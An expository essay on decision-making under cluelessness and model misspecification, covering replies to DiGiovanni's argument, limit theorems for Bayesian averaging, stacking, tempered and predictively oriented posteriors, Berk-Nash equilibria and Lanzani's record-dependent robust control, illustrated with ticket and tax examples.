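In *Announcing* (June 2026), Tremlett and Aldred invited critics to answer the argument on the online forum of the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. They offered prizes for the best essays and up to $50,000 for a contribution that changed the debate. Critics submitted 76 essays by the August deadline. The judges were DiGiovanni, Mogensen and a third person who had worked with DiGiovanni on related ideas. They chose three winners but did not award the large prize, and said that the essays had not significantly changed their minds. Because DiGiovanni and his collaborator were two of the three judges, this is weak evidence that the argument is sound.

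One of the winning essays argued that the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. In the earlier example, maximality permits the ticket, the mirror ticket and a sure 0.45 when the chance of success can be anything from 0 to 1. But the agent can also toss a fair coin to decide which ticket to buy. Like half a share in each, this plan is worth 0.5 whatever the chance of success, so it is always better than the sure 0.45. In general, if there are finitely many acts and the set of distributions is closed and convex, an act that is best under none of the distributions is worse than some randomised plan under all of them. The essay recommended choosing an act that is uniquely best under at least one distribution.

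This refutes the claim that no act is ever preferable to another, but it doesn't help an altruist much. One judge pointed out that the preference for the plan disappears once the coin lands, because the agent then holds a ticket it can't rank against the payment. An act can also be best under one distribution and terrible under another. The essay suggested a practical test, which would rule out a $5 donation because nobody could have grounds to think it better than both $4.99 and $5.01. After a commenter observed that the three donations might be equally good, the author conceded that the test doesn't work.

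Another winning essay objected that maximality lets a single distribution block a comparison. If an act's advantage over inaction ranges from −0.001 to a million across the distributions, maximality gives no reason to prefer the act. The essay proposed degrees of preference instead. One possible measure divides the difference between the midpoints of two acts' ranges by the sum of the ranges' half-widths. In the ticket example with later effects, this is (0.60 − 0.45) / (0.30 + 0.30) = 0.25, a mild preference for the ticket.

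The objection to maximality is good, but one of the judges noted a serious flaw in the formula. Suppose four distributions value act A at 1, −1, −1 and −1, and act B at 0, 0, 0 and −2. The midpoints of their ranges are 0 and −1, so the formula ranks A above B. Now suppose an event that happens whatever the agent does adds −1, −1, 1 and 1 to the values of both acts. A's range becomes −2 to 0 and B's becomes −1 to 1, so the formula ranks B above A, even though the difference between the acts is unchanged under each distribution. An altruist who counts everything in the universe would face such background events constantly.

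### Whether a best guess is worth following

Many critics would still act on our judgements about the distant future while accepting that they are poor. Gregory Lewis argues that forecasters beat chance on hard geopolitical questions without modelling every cause, and that similar guesses about which acts do more good should also beat chance. If such guesses were right 55 per cent of the time, a person who followed them in a thousand equally important choices would be right about 550 times, compared with about 500 for someone who tossed a coin.

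DiGiovanni disputes the 55 per cent because forecasters learn how their questions turn out, while nobody has observed the total consequences of an act. Intuitions may also reflect something other than the truth, such as which hypotheses people find interesting, and it is unclear how to weigh this against the forecasting record. Even a real signal may be too weak to settle a comparison. If it adds 0.05 to the ticket's lead under every distribution in the example above, that lead still ranges from −0.40 to 0.80. Maximality still permits the agent to follow its guess in such a case. DiGiovanni denies that the guess justifies an impartial preference, which is a weaker claim than saying people should stop acting on their guesses.

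Nate Soares, who criticised the maxmin agent Sir Percy, points out that people have to choose something. DiGiovanni agrees but replies that having to choose gives no impartial reason to choose one option over the other. Critics have also warned that someone with incomplete preferences can lose money. An agent that can't rank the ticket against the payment might swap the payment for the ticket, and then swap the ticket for the payment minus 0.01. The agent can avoid the loss by remembering the first swap and refusing the second. The argument that it shouldn't be allowed to do this assumes that only future outcomes should affect a choice. DiGiovanni finds that assumption much less plausible than his normative premise.

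Lewis and Carl Shulman also defend precise probabilities on the practical ground that they lead to better decisions. DiGiovanni objects that "better on average" already requires a distribution over the decisions a person will face. This objection is fair where the whole future is at stake, but when results come in, people can compare the two methods directly. *The Learning Trap* tries to make the practical case with simulated agents. In its first model, which provides feedback, agents that respond to cluelessness by doing nothing achieve nothing, while agents that pick any ambitious project not ruled out do about as well as confident maximisers of expected value. But DiGiovanni's argument doesn't favour inaction, and *The Learning Trap* grants that cosmic-scale effects provide no feedback. Its second model removes the feedback and leaves the agent with symmetric evidence about two acts.

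Even learning may not be clearly worthwhile under UEV. *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me* asks why impartial altruism should be special, when learning works in much the same way in many fields. DiGiovanni gives a strange answer. Suppose a person who studied more would find an act that is better than doing nothing by 0.1 under every distribution. Without the study, they would choose an act that is between 1 worse and 1 better than doing nothing, depending on the distribution. The first act does not beat the second under every distribution, so UEV gives them no reason to study. DiGiovanni calls this picture oversimplified and allows that some other principle might justify the study. The example seems to me a better argument against using maximality alone than against learning.

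### Must an altruist compare all the consequences?

*A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument* correctly points out that the normative premise concerns the verdict of a better-informed evaluator, and that a person can have indirect evidence of that verdict. If a reliable analyst who knew all the later effects told the agent to buy the ticket, the agent would have a reason to buy it without being able to describe a single effect. DiGiovanni's premise allows for this, since he accepts a rule of thumb when there is reason to believe that it tracks total consequences. But such an analyst is hard to find, because human experts are unaware of most of the same things, so the disagreement is still about how strong our indirect evidence is.

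Some entrants considered the normative premise unmotivated because there are other plausible ways of being impartial. The third winning essay defended a version of bracketing, which means setting aside the effects one is clueless about. Under this version, an agent considers how the choice affects each person, disregards those for whom this is indeterminate, and prefers an act that is better for some of the others and worse for none. A donor then has a reason to pay for a net that would protect a child from malaria, even if the donor is clueless about its total effect.

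This comes closer to how most people think about helping others, and I find it the most promising of the replies. Its weakness is that the results depend on how one identifies and groups the people affected. One judge suspected that a malaria donation would still be determinately good for some people in the far future and determinately bad for others, which would leave the donor clueless again. DiGiovanni similarly objects that the way one groups the effects one claims to be able to weigh seems arbitrary.

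### Agents with local goals

Little of this argument requires impartiality. A ticket buyer who cares only about their own money also has to consider everything that affects it, so a version of the normative premise applies. The conceptual premise applies to anyone with a sufficiently coarse understanding. Richard Ngo has therefore objected that people face the same problems in ordinary decisions, where they are presumably not clueless.

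DiGiovanni replies, as he did in the discussion of Tremlett and Aldred's announcement, that short-term estimates are imprecise too, but the choice usually doesn't depend on the imprecision. The ticket example illustrates this. If the good and bad turns were worth 0.1 and −0.1 instead of 0.5 and −0.5, the later effects of each option would be worth between −0.06 and 0.06. Buying the ticket would then be better by at least 0.03 under every distribution, so the agent should buy it. In familiar situations, people also understand roughly how things work and have often succeeded before, so they don't need a theory of unawareness to make everyday choices such as eating a sandwich.

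But a local goal does not guarantee that the missing effects are small. Suppose the buyer cares only about its own money and suspects that a failed ticket may leave it owing 10, with a probability anywhere from 0 to 0.05 per round. The ticket is then worth between 0.10 and 0.60, so maximality can't rank it against the sure 0.45. This buyer is as clueless as the altruist, and someone signing an unfamiliar contract may be too. However, the buyer can learn from how the tickets turn out, while an altruist who counts every effect on the distant future can't collect a similar record. If nobody incurs the debt in a thousand rounds, and the terms stay the same, a probability above 0.003 becomes hard to believe. The ticket is then worth at least 0.57, and the buyer can choose it with some confidence.

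## Limit theorems for Bayesian averaging without a true model

A buyer who rules out a large risk of debt after a thousand rounds is trusting experience to correct its beliefs. Limit theorems for Bayesian averaging support this trust when one of the models is true, because that model's weight then tends to one. When every model is false, the weights usually still settle on one of them.

### Where the weights go

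Robert Berk gave the basic result in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (1966). Under certain conditions, all the posterior weight ends up inside a set of models that Berk called the asymptotic carrier. When the data are independent draws from one true distribution p, the carrier consists of the best-fitting models, those with the smallest relative entropy from p.

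For two models A and B, the law of large numbers is enough to show this. Each result x multiplies the odds of A against B by A(x)/B(x), so after n rounds

log odds = log prior odds + Σ log [A(xᵢ) / B(xᵢ)], summed over the n results.

The average of the terms in this sum tends to R(p‖B) − R(p‖A). If A fits better than B, this difference is positive and the odds in favour of A grow exponentially, even if A fits badly too.

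Suppose the agent starts with equal weights on the success chances 0.2 and 0.6, and the true chance is 0.42. The ticket is then worth slightly less than the sure 0.45. The relative entropy is about 0.125 for the 0.2 model and 0.066 for the 0.6 model. After 100 rounds with the typical 42 successes, the odds for the 0.6 model are about 380 to 1. The agent now puts the chance of success at 0.599, so it buys the ticket and loses 0.03 a round on average. By chance, the agent is still refusing the ticket after 100 rounds in about a quarter of runs, but after 1,000 rounds in only 2 per cent.

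Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, extended the result to very large families of models and worked out how fast the weight concentrates. Let P* be the best-fitting model and εₙ a distance that shrinks as the number of observations n grows. Their theorem has two main conditions. The prior must give models that fit almost as well as P* a total weight of at least exp(−L·n·εₙ²), for some constant L. The family also can't be too complex, which they measure by the number of convex sets needed to cover the models around P*. This number may be at most exp(n·εₙ²). Then, for a large enough constant M,

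posterior weight of all models at least M·εₙ away from P* → 0.

The complexity condition matters because prior weight around the best-fitting model is not always enough to make the posterior concentrate there. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (2013) gives two counterexamples.

Kleijn and van der Vaart also assume that the best-fitting model has finite relative entropy from the truth, so their theorem doesn't cover outcomes that every model rules out. The theorem also assumes that the data come from a fixed source. If the agent's actions affect what it observes, Berk's result applies only once the agent's behaviour has settled, as *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) points out.

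### When the best fit gives the best decision

In the ticket problem, each success triples the odds for the 0.6 model and each failure halves them. In the long run, the posterior therefore concentrates on the 0.6 model if the true chance is above ln 2 / ln 6, or about 0.387. But the ticket is worth buying only if the chance is above 0.45. The agent learns to make the wrong choice if the true chance is between these two numbers, and the right choice if it is outside that range. Relative entropy determines the first threshold and doesn't depend on the sure payment, so the two thresholds would be equal only by coincidence.

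Learning made this agent worse off. Before it had any data, its average was 0.40, close to the true 0.42, and it correctly refused the ticket.

The best-fitting model does lead to the best decision when it is right about everything the decision depends on. Suppose a farmer estimates how crop yield varies with the amount of fertiliser and wrongly assumes normally distributed errors. Kleijn and van der Vaart's regression result implies that, under suitable conditions, the posterior still concentrates on the true curve. The farmer can rely on that curve to maximise the average yield, but not to estimate the chance of a disastrous harvest, because that depends on the distribution of the errors.

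### Why averaging turns into selection

Statisticians usually discuss this problem in terms that José Bernardo and Adrian Smith introduced. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, define three cases:

- M-closed: the true model is on the list, although nobody knows which one it is.
- M-complete: the true model is not on the list, but the analyst has a fuller model that represents their actual beliefs. They use the list because it is easier to compute with or explain.
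- M-open: the analyst knows that the true model is not on the list and can't write it down, for lack of time, expertise or computing power.

Realizability holds only in the M-closed case. An analyst can check a proposed decision against the fuller model in the M-complete case, but has only the data in the M-open case. *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026) describes an M-open case in which a language model writes the candidate statistical models, and there is no reason to expect any of them to be true.

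Bayesian averaging is appropriate in the M-closed case. In the other two, as Yao and colleagues explain, it eventually selects the single model with the smallest relative entropy. This happens because each model's weight, such as 0.55 for the 0.6 model, is the probability that it generated all the results. Bayes' rule compares the hypothesis that the 0.6 model generated them all with the hypothesis that the 0.2 model did, and a long record nearly always favours one of the two overwhelmingly. The hypotheses don't include a fixed blend of the models, so a blend can't gain weight even though it might describe every round better than either model does.

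Before the weights settle, they can also depend on features of the list that have little to do with accuracy. Yao and colleagues note that if a parameter is likely to lie between −1 and 1, widening its normal prior from a scale of 10 to 100 barely changes the model's estimates but divides the model's posterior probability by about 10. Listing the same model twice, with the standard prior weight on each copy, doubles that model's total weight.

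### Certainty about one of two wrong models

When two equally wrong models start with equal weights, Bayesian averaging tends to put nearly all the weight on one of them as data accumulate. Yang and Zhu (2018) show this in *The good, the bad, and the ugly* by tossing a fair coin and comparing a model that gives heads a chance of 0.4 with one that gives it 0.6. The posterior probability of the first model is between 0.01 and 0.99 only if the number of heads is within five of half the tosses. This happens in 27 per cent of data sets after 1,000 tosses, and in fewer than 1 per cent after a million. In all the others, one of the models has a posterior probability of at least 0.99.

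If one model is slightly better, it eventually receives almost all the weight, but this can take a long time. When Yang and Zhu replaced the 0.4 model with 0.42, the worse model, 0.6, still received more than 99 per cent of the weight in 14.8 per cent of data sets of 1,000 tosses. The chance of this stays above 1 per cent for every sample size from 36 to 11,611. In their words, the method "may become overconfident before it becomes reliable". This overconfidence requires the models to err in opposite directions. With models of 0.4 and 0.42, the evidence consistently favours 0.42.

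Yang and Zhu wanted to explain why Bayesian analyses of genetic data often report near-certainty about how species are related. One of the first such analyses, on five species of great apes, gave its preferred evolutionary tree a probability of 0.9999 from only 739 sites in the DNA. Different methods of analysis sometimes give similarly high support to conflicting trees, which can't all be right. Yang and Zhu plausibly suggest that misspecification is a major factor, although their theory doesn't show how much of the overconfidence in real studies it accounts for.

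The ticket has the same problem when its true chance is exactly ln 2 / ln 6. The log odds then tend neither to rise nor to fall but wander ever more widely, so the agent keeps swinging between near-certainty of one model and near-certainty of the other. After 1,000 rounds it is buying in about half of all runs, at a loss of 0.063 a round. Berk had already given an example in which the weights never converge within the carrier. In *Consistency a Posteriori* (1970), he gave conditions under which they converge to a single point, again without assuming that the model is correct.

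### A guarantee for logarithmic loss

Bayesian averaging keeps one strong guarantee even when all its models are false. The log loss of a forecast is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Let L be the total log loss over a sequence of results, and w(q) the prior weight of a model q. For every model in the set and every possible sequence,

L(Bayesian mixture) ≤ L(q) − log w(q).

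Grünwald and Langford, in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, give the short proof:

1. Multiplying the mixture's successive forecasts gives the probability it assigns to the whole sequence, so L(mixture) is minus the log of that probability.
2. The probability is a sum, Σ w(q)·q(sequence), and none of its terms is negative. The sum is therefore at least as large as any one term w(q)·q(sequence).
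3. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides reverses the inequality and gives the bound.

With two models at equal weights, the mixture's total log loss exceeds that of the better model by at most ln 2, about 0.7, over any number of rounds. The proof doesn't use a true distribution, so the bound holds even if the outcomes drift, depend on one another or come from an opponent.

The benchmark may still be poor. When the true chance is 0.42, the 0.6 model has an average log loss of 0.746 a round, which is worse than the 0.693 that someone who knew nothing about the tickets would get by always forecasting 0.5. The bound is also uninformative if every model assigns probability zero to some result, since L(q) is then infinite for all of them.

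The bound does not carry over to other losses, which is more important for decisions. The best model in this set by money earned is 0.2, because an agent who believed it would refuse the ticket and earn 0.45. The mixture has lower log loss than that model but earns 0.03 less per round, so its total shortfall grows without limit.

Grünwald and Langford prove a more surprising failure in classification, where the task is to predict a label of 0 or 1. They turn each classifier into a probability model by assuming that it errs at a constant rate, independently of the input. The model closest to the truth in relative entropy is the one built from the classifier with the lowest error rate, provided this rate is below one half. The best-fitting model therefore gives the best decision, so the problem in the ticket example doesn't arise.

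But the set also contains infinitely many bad classifiers. In the simplest version, these get all the easy examples right and guess at random on the hard ones. There are so many that at least one will have made no mistakes so far by luck. If the prior falls slowly enough along the list of classifiers, this lucky one's small prior weight is still enough for its perfect record to give it more posterior weight than the good classifier. It makes mistakes on later examples, but by then another has been lucky for longer. With a good classifier that errs 20 per cent of the time, Bayesian classification can have an error rate arbitrarily close to 36 per cent, however much data it has.

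This doesn't contradict the log-loss bound. By Bayes' rule,

L(mixture) = L(q) − log w(q) + log (posterior weight of q).

As the good classifier's posterior weight goes to zero, the last term becomes more and more negative. The mixture therefore has a lower log loss than the good classifier but makes more mistakes. Its log loss still limits how many it can make, because each mistake means that the mixture gave the true label a probability of at most one half, a loss of at least one bit. But if the good classifier has an error rate of 20 per cent, this only limits the mixture's long-run error rate to 72 per cent, a weaker guarantee than tossing a coin would give.

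Grünwald and Langford's example needs an infinitely flexible set of classifiers. With a finite set, the weight eventually concentrates on the best one. The example is therefore evidence of what the general theorems can't guarantee, but not much evidence of how often such failures occur. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) calls the example quite artificial, but adds that Grünwald and van Ommen later found similar behaviour in ordinary linear regression.

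### Stacking

Stacking drops the question of which model is true and looks for the blend that predicts best. In Yao and colleagues' version, the weights w₁, …, w_K are the non-negative numbers that sum to one and maximise

(1/n) · Σᵢ log [ Σₖ wₖ · p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ, Mₖ) ].

Here y₋ᵢ is the data without observation i, so each model has to predict a result that it was not fitted to. The models 0.2 and 0.6 have nothing to fit, and the rule simply chooses the blend that comes closest to the observed frequency. With 42 per cent successes, it gives the 0.6 model a weight of 0.55 and the 0.2 model 0.45:

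0.55 × 0.6 + 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.42.

The agent now refuses the ticket. Stacking recovers the true chance of 0.42 exactly, because it lies between the two models' probabilities. If those probabilities were 0.5 and 0.6 instead, stacking would put all the weight on the 0.5 model and the agent would keep buying.

Yao and colleagues compared stacking with Bayesian averaging on data from a normal distribution with mean 3.4, using eight candidate models with means from 1 to 8. Bayesian averaging converged on the model with mean 3. Stacking kept a combination of models and predicted better except in extremely small samples, though no combination of the eight could reproduce the true distribution. Adding more copies of the model with mean 4 made the Bayesian forecasts worse but did not affect stacking. Stacking also did best overall in another simulation, where the outcome depended on 15 variables but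 each candidate model used only one.

Stacking needs enough data. Yao and colleagues found that their estimates of predictive accuracy were poor with fewer than five observations per parameter, which made the weights unstable. The weights also lack the justification that Bayesian probabilities have. *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings* (2016) shows that in M-complete problems, stacking approaches the prediction a Bayesian would choose. There is no such result for M-open problems, because convergence can't be defined without a probability distribution. Stacking may still work well there, but the argument for using it is then its past performance.

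### Tempered posteriors

Tempering keeps Bayes' rule but makes the agent learn more slowly. It raises the probability of the data under each model to a power η, the learning rate:

tempered weight of q ∝ w(q) · q(data)^η.

This is Bayes' rule when η = 1, and the data have no effect when η = 0. Setting η below one is a natural remedy when a model overstates how much information the data contain. Suppose the issuer decides the outcome once every two rounds, so that each result appears twice. After 100 rounds, an agent that treats the rounds as independent counts 100 results when there are only 50. Setting η to one half corrects the double counting exactly.

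Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, reviews several ways of choosing the rate η, for instance so that 95% intervals contain the target value 95% of the time. In models with several parameters, a single rate generally can't correct the uncertainty about all of them. Standard Bayesian methods can't learn η from the data, according to *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, which describes a separate algorithm for learning it, the Safe Bayesian.

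*Asymptotics of Gibbs Posterior Measures on Infinite-Dimensional Hypothesis Spaces* (2026) shows that when tempered and ordinary posteriors settle, they settle on the same models, even under misspecification. The table gives the share of runs in which each agent buys the ticket when the true chance is 0.42 and buying is a mistake.

| Method, with models 0.2 and 0.6 | Buys after 100 rounds | Buys after 1,000 rounds |
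|---|---|---|
| Bayesian averaging | 76% | 98% |
| Tempered, η = 0.1 | 54% | 97% |
| Stacking | 24% | 3% |

The tempered agent would refuse the ticket after a typical record only if it counted all its data as fewer than about nine rounds, whether it had seen a hundred rounds or a million. Nothing in the data it uses to compare the two models would give it a reason to do that.

Tempering can therefore help an agent that is overconfident or fails to reach the best-fitting model, but it can't help when the best-fitting model leads to the wrong act. *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (2024) shows that tempering can also improve forecasts in small samples. In large samples, the choice of rate makes little difference to forecasts.

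### Posteriors built for decisions or predictions

Jewson also describes a more general justification for Bayes' rule, due to Bissiri and others, that doesn't require a true model. Among all ways of distributing weight over the models, the posterior W is the one that minimises

Σ W(q) · L(q) + R(W‖prior).

The first term is the average log loss of the models on the data, and the second penalises departures from the prior. Anyone who accepts this trade-off can use Bayes' rule with false models. They can also replace log loss with a loss that suits their purpose, which gives a Gibbs posterior.

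In the ticket problem, each model's loss could be minus the money an agent would have earned by following that model's advice. After 100 rounds with 42 successes, the 0.2 model's advice would have earned 45 and the 0.6 model's 42. The odds are then e³, or about 20 to 1, for the 0.2 model, and the agent correctly refuses the ticket. But its estimate of the chance of success is now only 0.22. If the sure payment drops to 0.35, the agent has to recalculate all the weights from the old results, or it will refuse again, this time wrongly. Counting the payoffs in cents would also multiply the log odds by a hundred, so, as Jewson notes, the user has to calibrate the scale of the loss.

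Gibbs posteriors still normally concentrate on one model. McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, trace this to the first term of the formula, which averages the losses of the separate models. They score the averaged forecast instead. With log loss and the same penalty, their posterior minimises

L(Σ W(q) · q) + R(W‖prior).

The change resembles stacking with a prior. In the ticket example, if the models start with equal weights, 42 successes in 100 rounds give the 0.6 model a weight of about 0.55, and more data with the same frequency leave it there. If one of the models were true, the weight would concentrate on it as usual.

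McLatchie and colleagues prove that when some blend of models predicts better than every single model, their posterior eventually predicts better than Bayesian and Gibbs posteriors that use the same score. If a blend matches the truth, as it does here, their posterior's forecasts converge to the truth. When blending can't improve on the best single model, their posterior has no comparable advantage.

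They also applied the method to 5,988 putts by professional golfers, using a standard model in which success depends on distance. The Bayesian posterior concentrated on one curve, while theirs gave weight to two groups of curves, possibly because there are two kinds of golfer. On about 78,000 astronomical objects, the new method's prediction intervals were much closer to their stated coverage than the Bayesian ones. These results are encouraging, but they come from the method's inventors and cover a few data sets.

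*Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties* (2026) concludes that generalised Bayesian methods such as tempering are no "panacea" for misspecification and turns to prediction-oriented methods instead. *Predictively-Oriented Kalman Filtering* (2026) adapts the prediction-oriented approach to tracking a changing quantity, where ordinary and generalised posteriors can become far too narrow.

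The new posterior has drawbacks that Bayes' rule avoids. The agent has no simple way to update it when another result arrives, so it has to recompute the posterior from the whole record. This computation is demanding, and simple implementations are infeasible for problems with many parameters. The theory also assumes independent data, although McLatchie and colleagues report good results on spatially related house prices.

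## Theorems on agents whose actions shape their data

The limit theorems above apply to an agent whose choices don't affect what it learns, as in the ticket problem. But someone choosing a medicine or a price usually sees only the results of that choice.

Suppose an agent chooses each round between a sure 0.45 and a ticket that pays 1 if it wins, and sees the ticket's outcome only when it buys. It gives equal weight to two models, which put the chance of winning at 0.2 and 0.6, and the true chance is 0.6. Its average estimate is 0.4, so it takes the sure 0.45, learns nothing about the ticket, and does the same in every later round. It earns 0.15 less per round on average than it would by buying, although one of its models is correct. This is a self-confirming trap, a one-player case of the self-confirming equilibria that Formenti studied in games.

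Seeing fewer outcomes can also help. If the true chance is 0.42, this agent correctly keeps refusing, whereas the agent that saw every outcome learned to buy.

### Berk-Nash equilibrium

When all the models are wrong, the best-fitting one can depend on what the agent does. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) describes a monopolist who assumes a straight-line relation where the true one may be curved. The line that fits best near a high price may fit badly near a low one. The firm's price therefore affects the line it estimates, which in turn affects the price it charges.

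Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, describe where such a process can come to rest. Let p*ₐ be the true distribution of results when the agent takes action a, and qₐ the distribution that model q predicts. Action a is a Berk-Nash equilibrium if some belief over the models meets two conditions:

- it gives weight only to the models with the smallest R(p*ₐ‖qₐ), which fit the results of a best;
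- a has the highest expected utility under it.

If the best fit is perfect, the equilibrium is self-confirming.

Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, gives a numerical version of an example from Esponda and Pouzo. A worker can earn 1 with low effort, or 2 with high effort, which lowers the worker's payoff by 0.4. The average tax rate is 1/4 on the lower income and 1/2 on the higher one, so low effort is worth 3/4 and high effort is worth 2 × 1/2 − 0.4 = 3/5. But the worker assumes that the rate is the same at every income.

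| Current choice | Flat rate the worker infers | Expected from low effort | Expected from high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low effort | 1/4 | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| High effort | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

High effort is the only Berk-Nash equilibrium, and the worker loses 0.15 a period by choosing it. The worker correctly estimates the payoff from high effort and is wrong only about the alternative.

Experimenting would solve the ticket buyer's problem, because the buyer only has to buy often enough to learn that the chance is 0.6. *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (2015) points out that an action may look optimal only because the agent is not updating its beliefs, and defines a stricter equilibrium that persists when the agent experiments. But experimenting doesn't help the worker, because any mixture of the two effort levels leads to an estimated flat rate between 1/4 and 1/2,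 and high effort looks better at every flat rate below 0.6.

### Learning that never settles

An agent may also never settle on one action. Suppose that in each round it can choose a red ticket, a blue ticket or a sure payment of 0.45. Each ticket pays 1 if it succeeds, and the agent sees the outcome only of a ticket it chooses. Model A gives red a success chance of 0.8 and blue 0.4, and model B gives the reverse. The true chance is 0.4 for both. An agent that favours A chooses red, succeeds 40 per cent of the time and comes to favour B. It then chooses blue until the same success rate leads it back to A. Each ticket it chooses moves the log odds by 0.38 on average towards the model it currently favours less. Even at equal weights each ticket looks worth 0.6, so the agent never takes the sure 0.45 and continues to average 0.40 a round.

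Yaw Nyarko showed in 1991 that a monopolist with a wrong model can change its price in cycles of this kind. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) studies posterior sampling, in which the agent draws a model at random according to the current weights and acts as if it were true. When each model leads to actions that produce evidence against it, this agent also keeps switching between models, no matter how much data it has. Someone watching a firm change its prices this way might wrongly conclude that the market was changing.

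### Doubt that depends on the record

The agents so far trust their models completely, however badly the models fit. The criterion of Hansen and Sargent allows for doubt, but at a fixed strength λ. Lanzani makes the strength depend on the record. The agent updates its weights by Bayes' rule and scores an action by the weighted average of its multiplier values. This is the Bayesian version of the criterion described earlier, which Lanzani calls average robust control. Let κ be 1/λ, so that a higher κ means more doubt. After t rounds,

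κ = LLR / (c · t),

where c is a positive constant and LLR is the log-likelihood ratio:

LLR = log [highest probability any alternative gives the record / highest probability any of the agent's models gives it].

The log-likelihood ratio (LLR) compares the agent's models with a wider set of distributions that includes the true one. As the number of observations t grows, LLR/t approaches the relative entropy of the true distribution with respect to the agent's best-fitting model, averaged over the actions the agent takes.

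In the original ticket problem, where the agent sees every outcome, the set of alternatives can include every constant chance of success. With models 0.2 and 0.6 and 42 successes in 100 rounds, the log-likelihood ratio per round (LLR/t) is 0.066. If c is 0.05, κ is about 1.3. The agent then values the ticket at about 0.44 and refuses it, whereas ordinary averaging values it at 0.599.

| True chance | Averaging | Lanzani's rule, c = 0.05 | Better choice |
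|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | buys | refuses | refuse |
| 0.44 | buys | buys | refuse |
| 0.60 | buys | buys | buy |
| 0.80 | buys | refuses | buy |

In the last row, the agent turns down an excellent ticket because the ticket succeeds more often than expected. The rule measures how badly the models fit, regardless of whether the surprise is good or bad. The refusal loses 0.35 a round, far more than the 0.03 the rule saves at 0.42. Changing c doesn't remove the problem, because any c low enough to make the agent refuse at 0.42 also makes it refuse at 0.80.

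### Two requirements

Lanzani defends the rule with two requirements on long-run payoffs. The first is safety. With probability one, and whatever the truth, the agent's long-run average payoff must be at least

max over actions a of [min over outcomes y of u(a, y)] − ε.

In the ticket problem this is 0.45 − ε, since the sure payment always yields 0.45.

The second requirement, "self-confirming under correct specification", applies when some model is very close to the truth for every action. The agent must then do at most ε worse than an expected-utility maximiser caught in a self-confirming trap. It may still refuse a good ticket whose results it never sees, but doubt must not add noticeably to the loss.

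Lanzani's Theorem 1 states that for every decision problem and every ε above zero, some c makes the rule meet both requirements. The argument for safety starts with an agent that keeps choosing an action that yields clearly less than the guaranteed payoff. Its models must fit the results badly, because otherwise it would know the action was worse and stop. The bad fit keeps LLR/t above some positive level. With a small enough c, the agent then doubts its models so much that it values the action at close to its worst outcome and prefers the guaranteed payoff. When a model is nearly right, LLR/t stays small, so the agent behaves almost like an expected-utility maximiser.

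The converse concerns agents whose doubt follows a different rule. A lenient agent's κ becomes negligible relative to LLR/t, while a demanding agent's κ grows without bound relative to it. Lanzani proves that in some decision problems neither kind can meet both requirements. The proof uses a problem in which the agent either bets on heads or tails, winning or losing 1, or stays out and gets 0. The agent has two models, which put the probability of heads at 0.9 and 0.4, and it starts with equal weight on each.

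Plain expected utility does not satisfy safety when the true chance of heads is 0.6. The 0.4 model fits better, with a relative entropy of 0.08 against 0.31 for the other model, so the agent ends up betting on tails and loses 0.2 a round. A lenient agent does the same once its doubt has faded. Under Lanzani's rule, the agent does not bet if c is below 0.2.

Permanent maxmin fails the second requirement. The worst-case expected payoff across the two models is −0.2 for heads and −0.8 for tails, so a maxmin agent always stays out. If the true chance is exactly 0.9, it gives up 0.8 a round. A demanding agent makes the same mistake when the true chance is 0.91, because the small misfit never disappears and the agent's doubt grows without limit.

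These failures can take a very long time to appear. One demanding rule that Lanzani mentions divides the LLR by √t instead of ct. If the true chance of heads is 0.91, an agent using this rule would bet on heads for about 15 million rounds before withdrawing.

The theorem is narrower than Lanzani's claim that the two requirements uniquely characterise the rule. It excludes rules under which doubt eventually becomes negligible or unbounded relative to LLR/t, but not one under which doubt is always twice as large. The right c also depends on the decision problem and on ε. The agent therefore still has to choose a number, as it did with λ, but it no longer has to choose how doubt responds to evidence.

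### Where each kind of agent ends up

Theorem 2 describes agents that eventually settle on one action, although none of their models exactly describes that action's results. The lenient agent settles on a Berk-Nash equilibrium, so it maximises expected utility under its best-fitting models. The demanding agent becomes an extreme maxmin agent that judges each action by the worst outcome its models allow. It would value the ticket at 0, even though the ticket is worth 0.2 under the worse model.

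Lanzani calls an agent statistically sophisticated if its doubt is proportional to LLR/t. Such an agent settles on a c-robust equilibrium, where it uses the robust control criterion with its best-fitting models and κ equals their relative entropy from the truth divided by c. Its long-run caution therefore depends partly on how well its models explain the outcomes of the action it settled on, so two agents with the same models and the same rule can end up with different attitudes to uncertainty.

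In the tax example, the worker also expects the tax rate to vary randomly with variance 2, though the true variance is 1. With normally distributed noise, the multiplier value is the expected payoff minus κ/2 times its variance, and higher income multiplies the noise. A worker who infers a flat rate of 1/2 therefore values low effort at 0.50 − κ and high effort at 0.60 − 4κ, so low effort is better once κ exceeds 1/30. The relative entropy is about 0.097, so high effort stops being an equilibrium when c is below about 2.9. Lanzani uses c = 10 and reports that high effort is not an equilibrium, but κ is then only about 0.01, so high effort remains an equilibrium.

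At c = 1, low effort is not an equilibrium either, because a worker who infers a rate of 1/4 is tempted to work harder. The worker can then alternate, choosing high effort in about a fifth of periods. Low effort becomes an equilibrium when c is below about 0.83.

The doubt that helps this worker comes from the wrong variance, not from the false belief in a flat tax. If the worker had the variance right, the model would fit the results of high effort perfectly, because its only error would concern an action the worker never takes. LLR/t would then go to zero, and high effort would remain an equilibrium at every c.

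Lanzani proves a more general result for agents who treat a falling average return as constant, such as a firm that ignores the effect of its output on the price. These agents do too much in a Berk-Nash equilibrium, and doubt about their model never makes them do more. Lanzani also relates this result to a survey of taxpayers.

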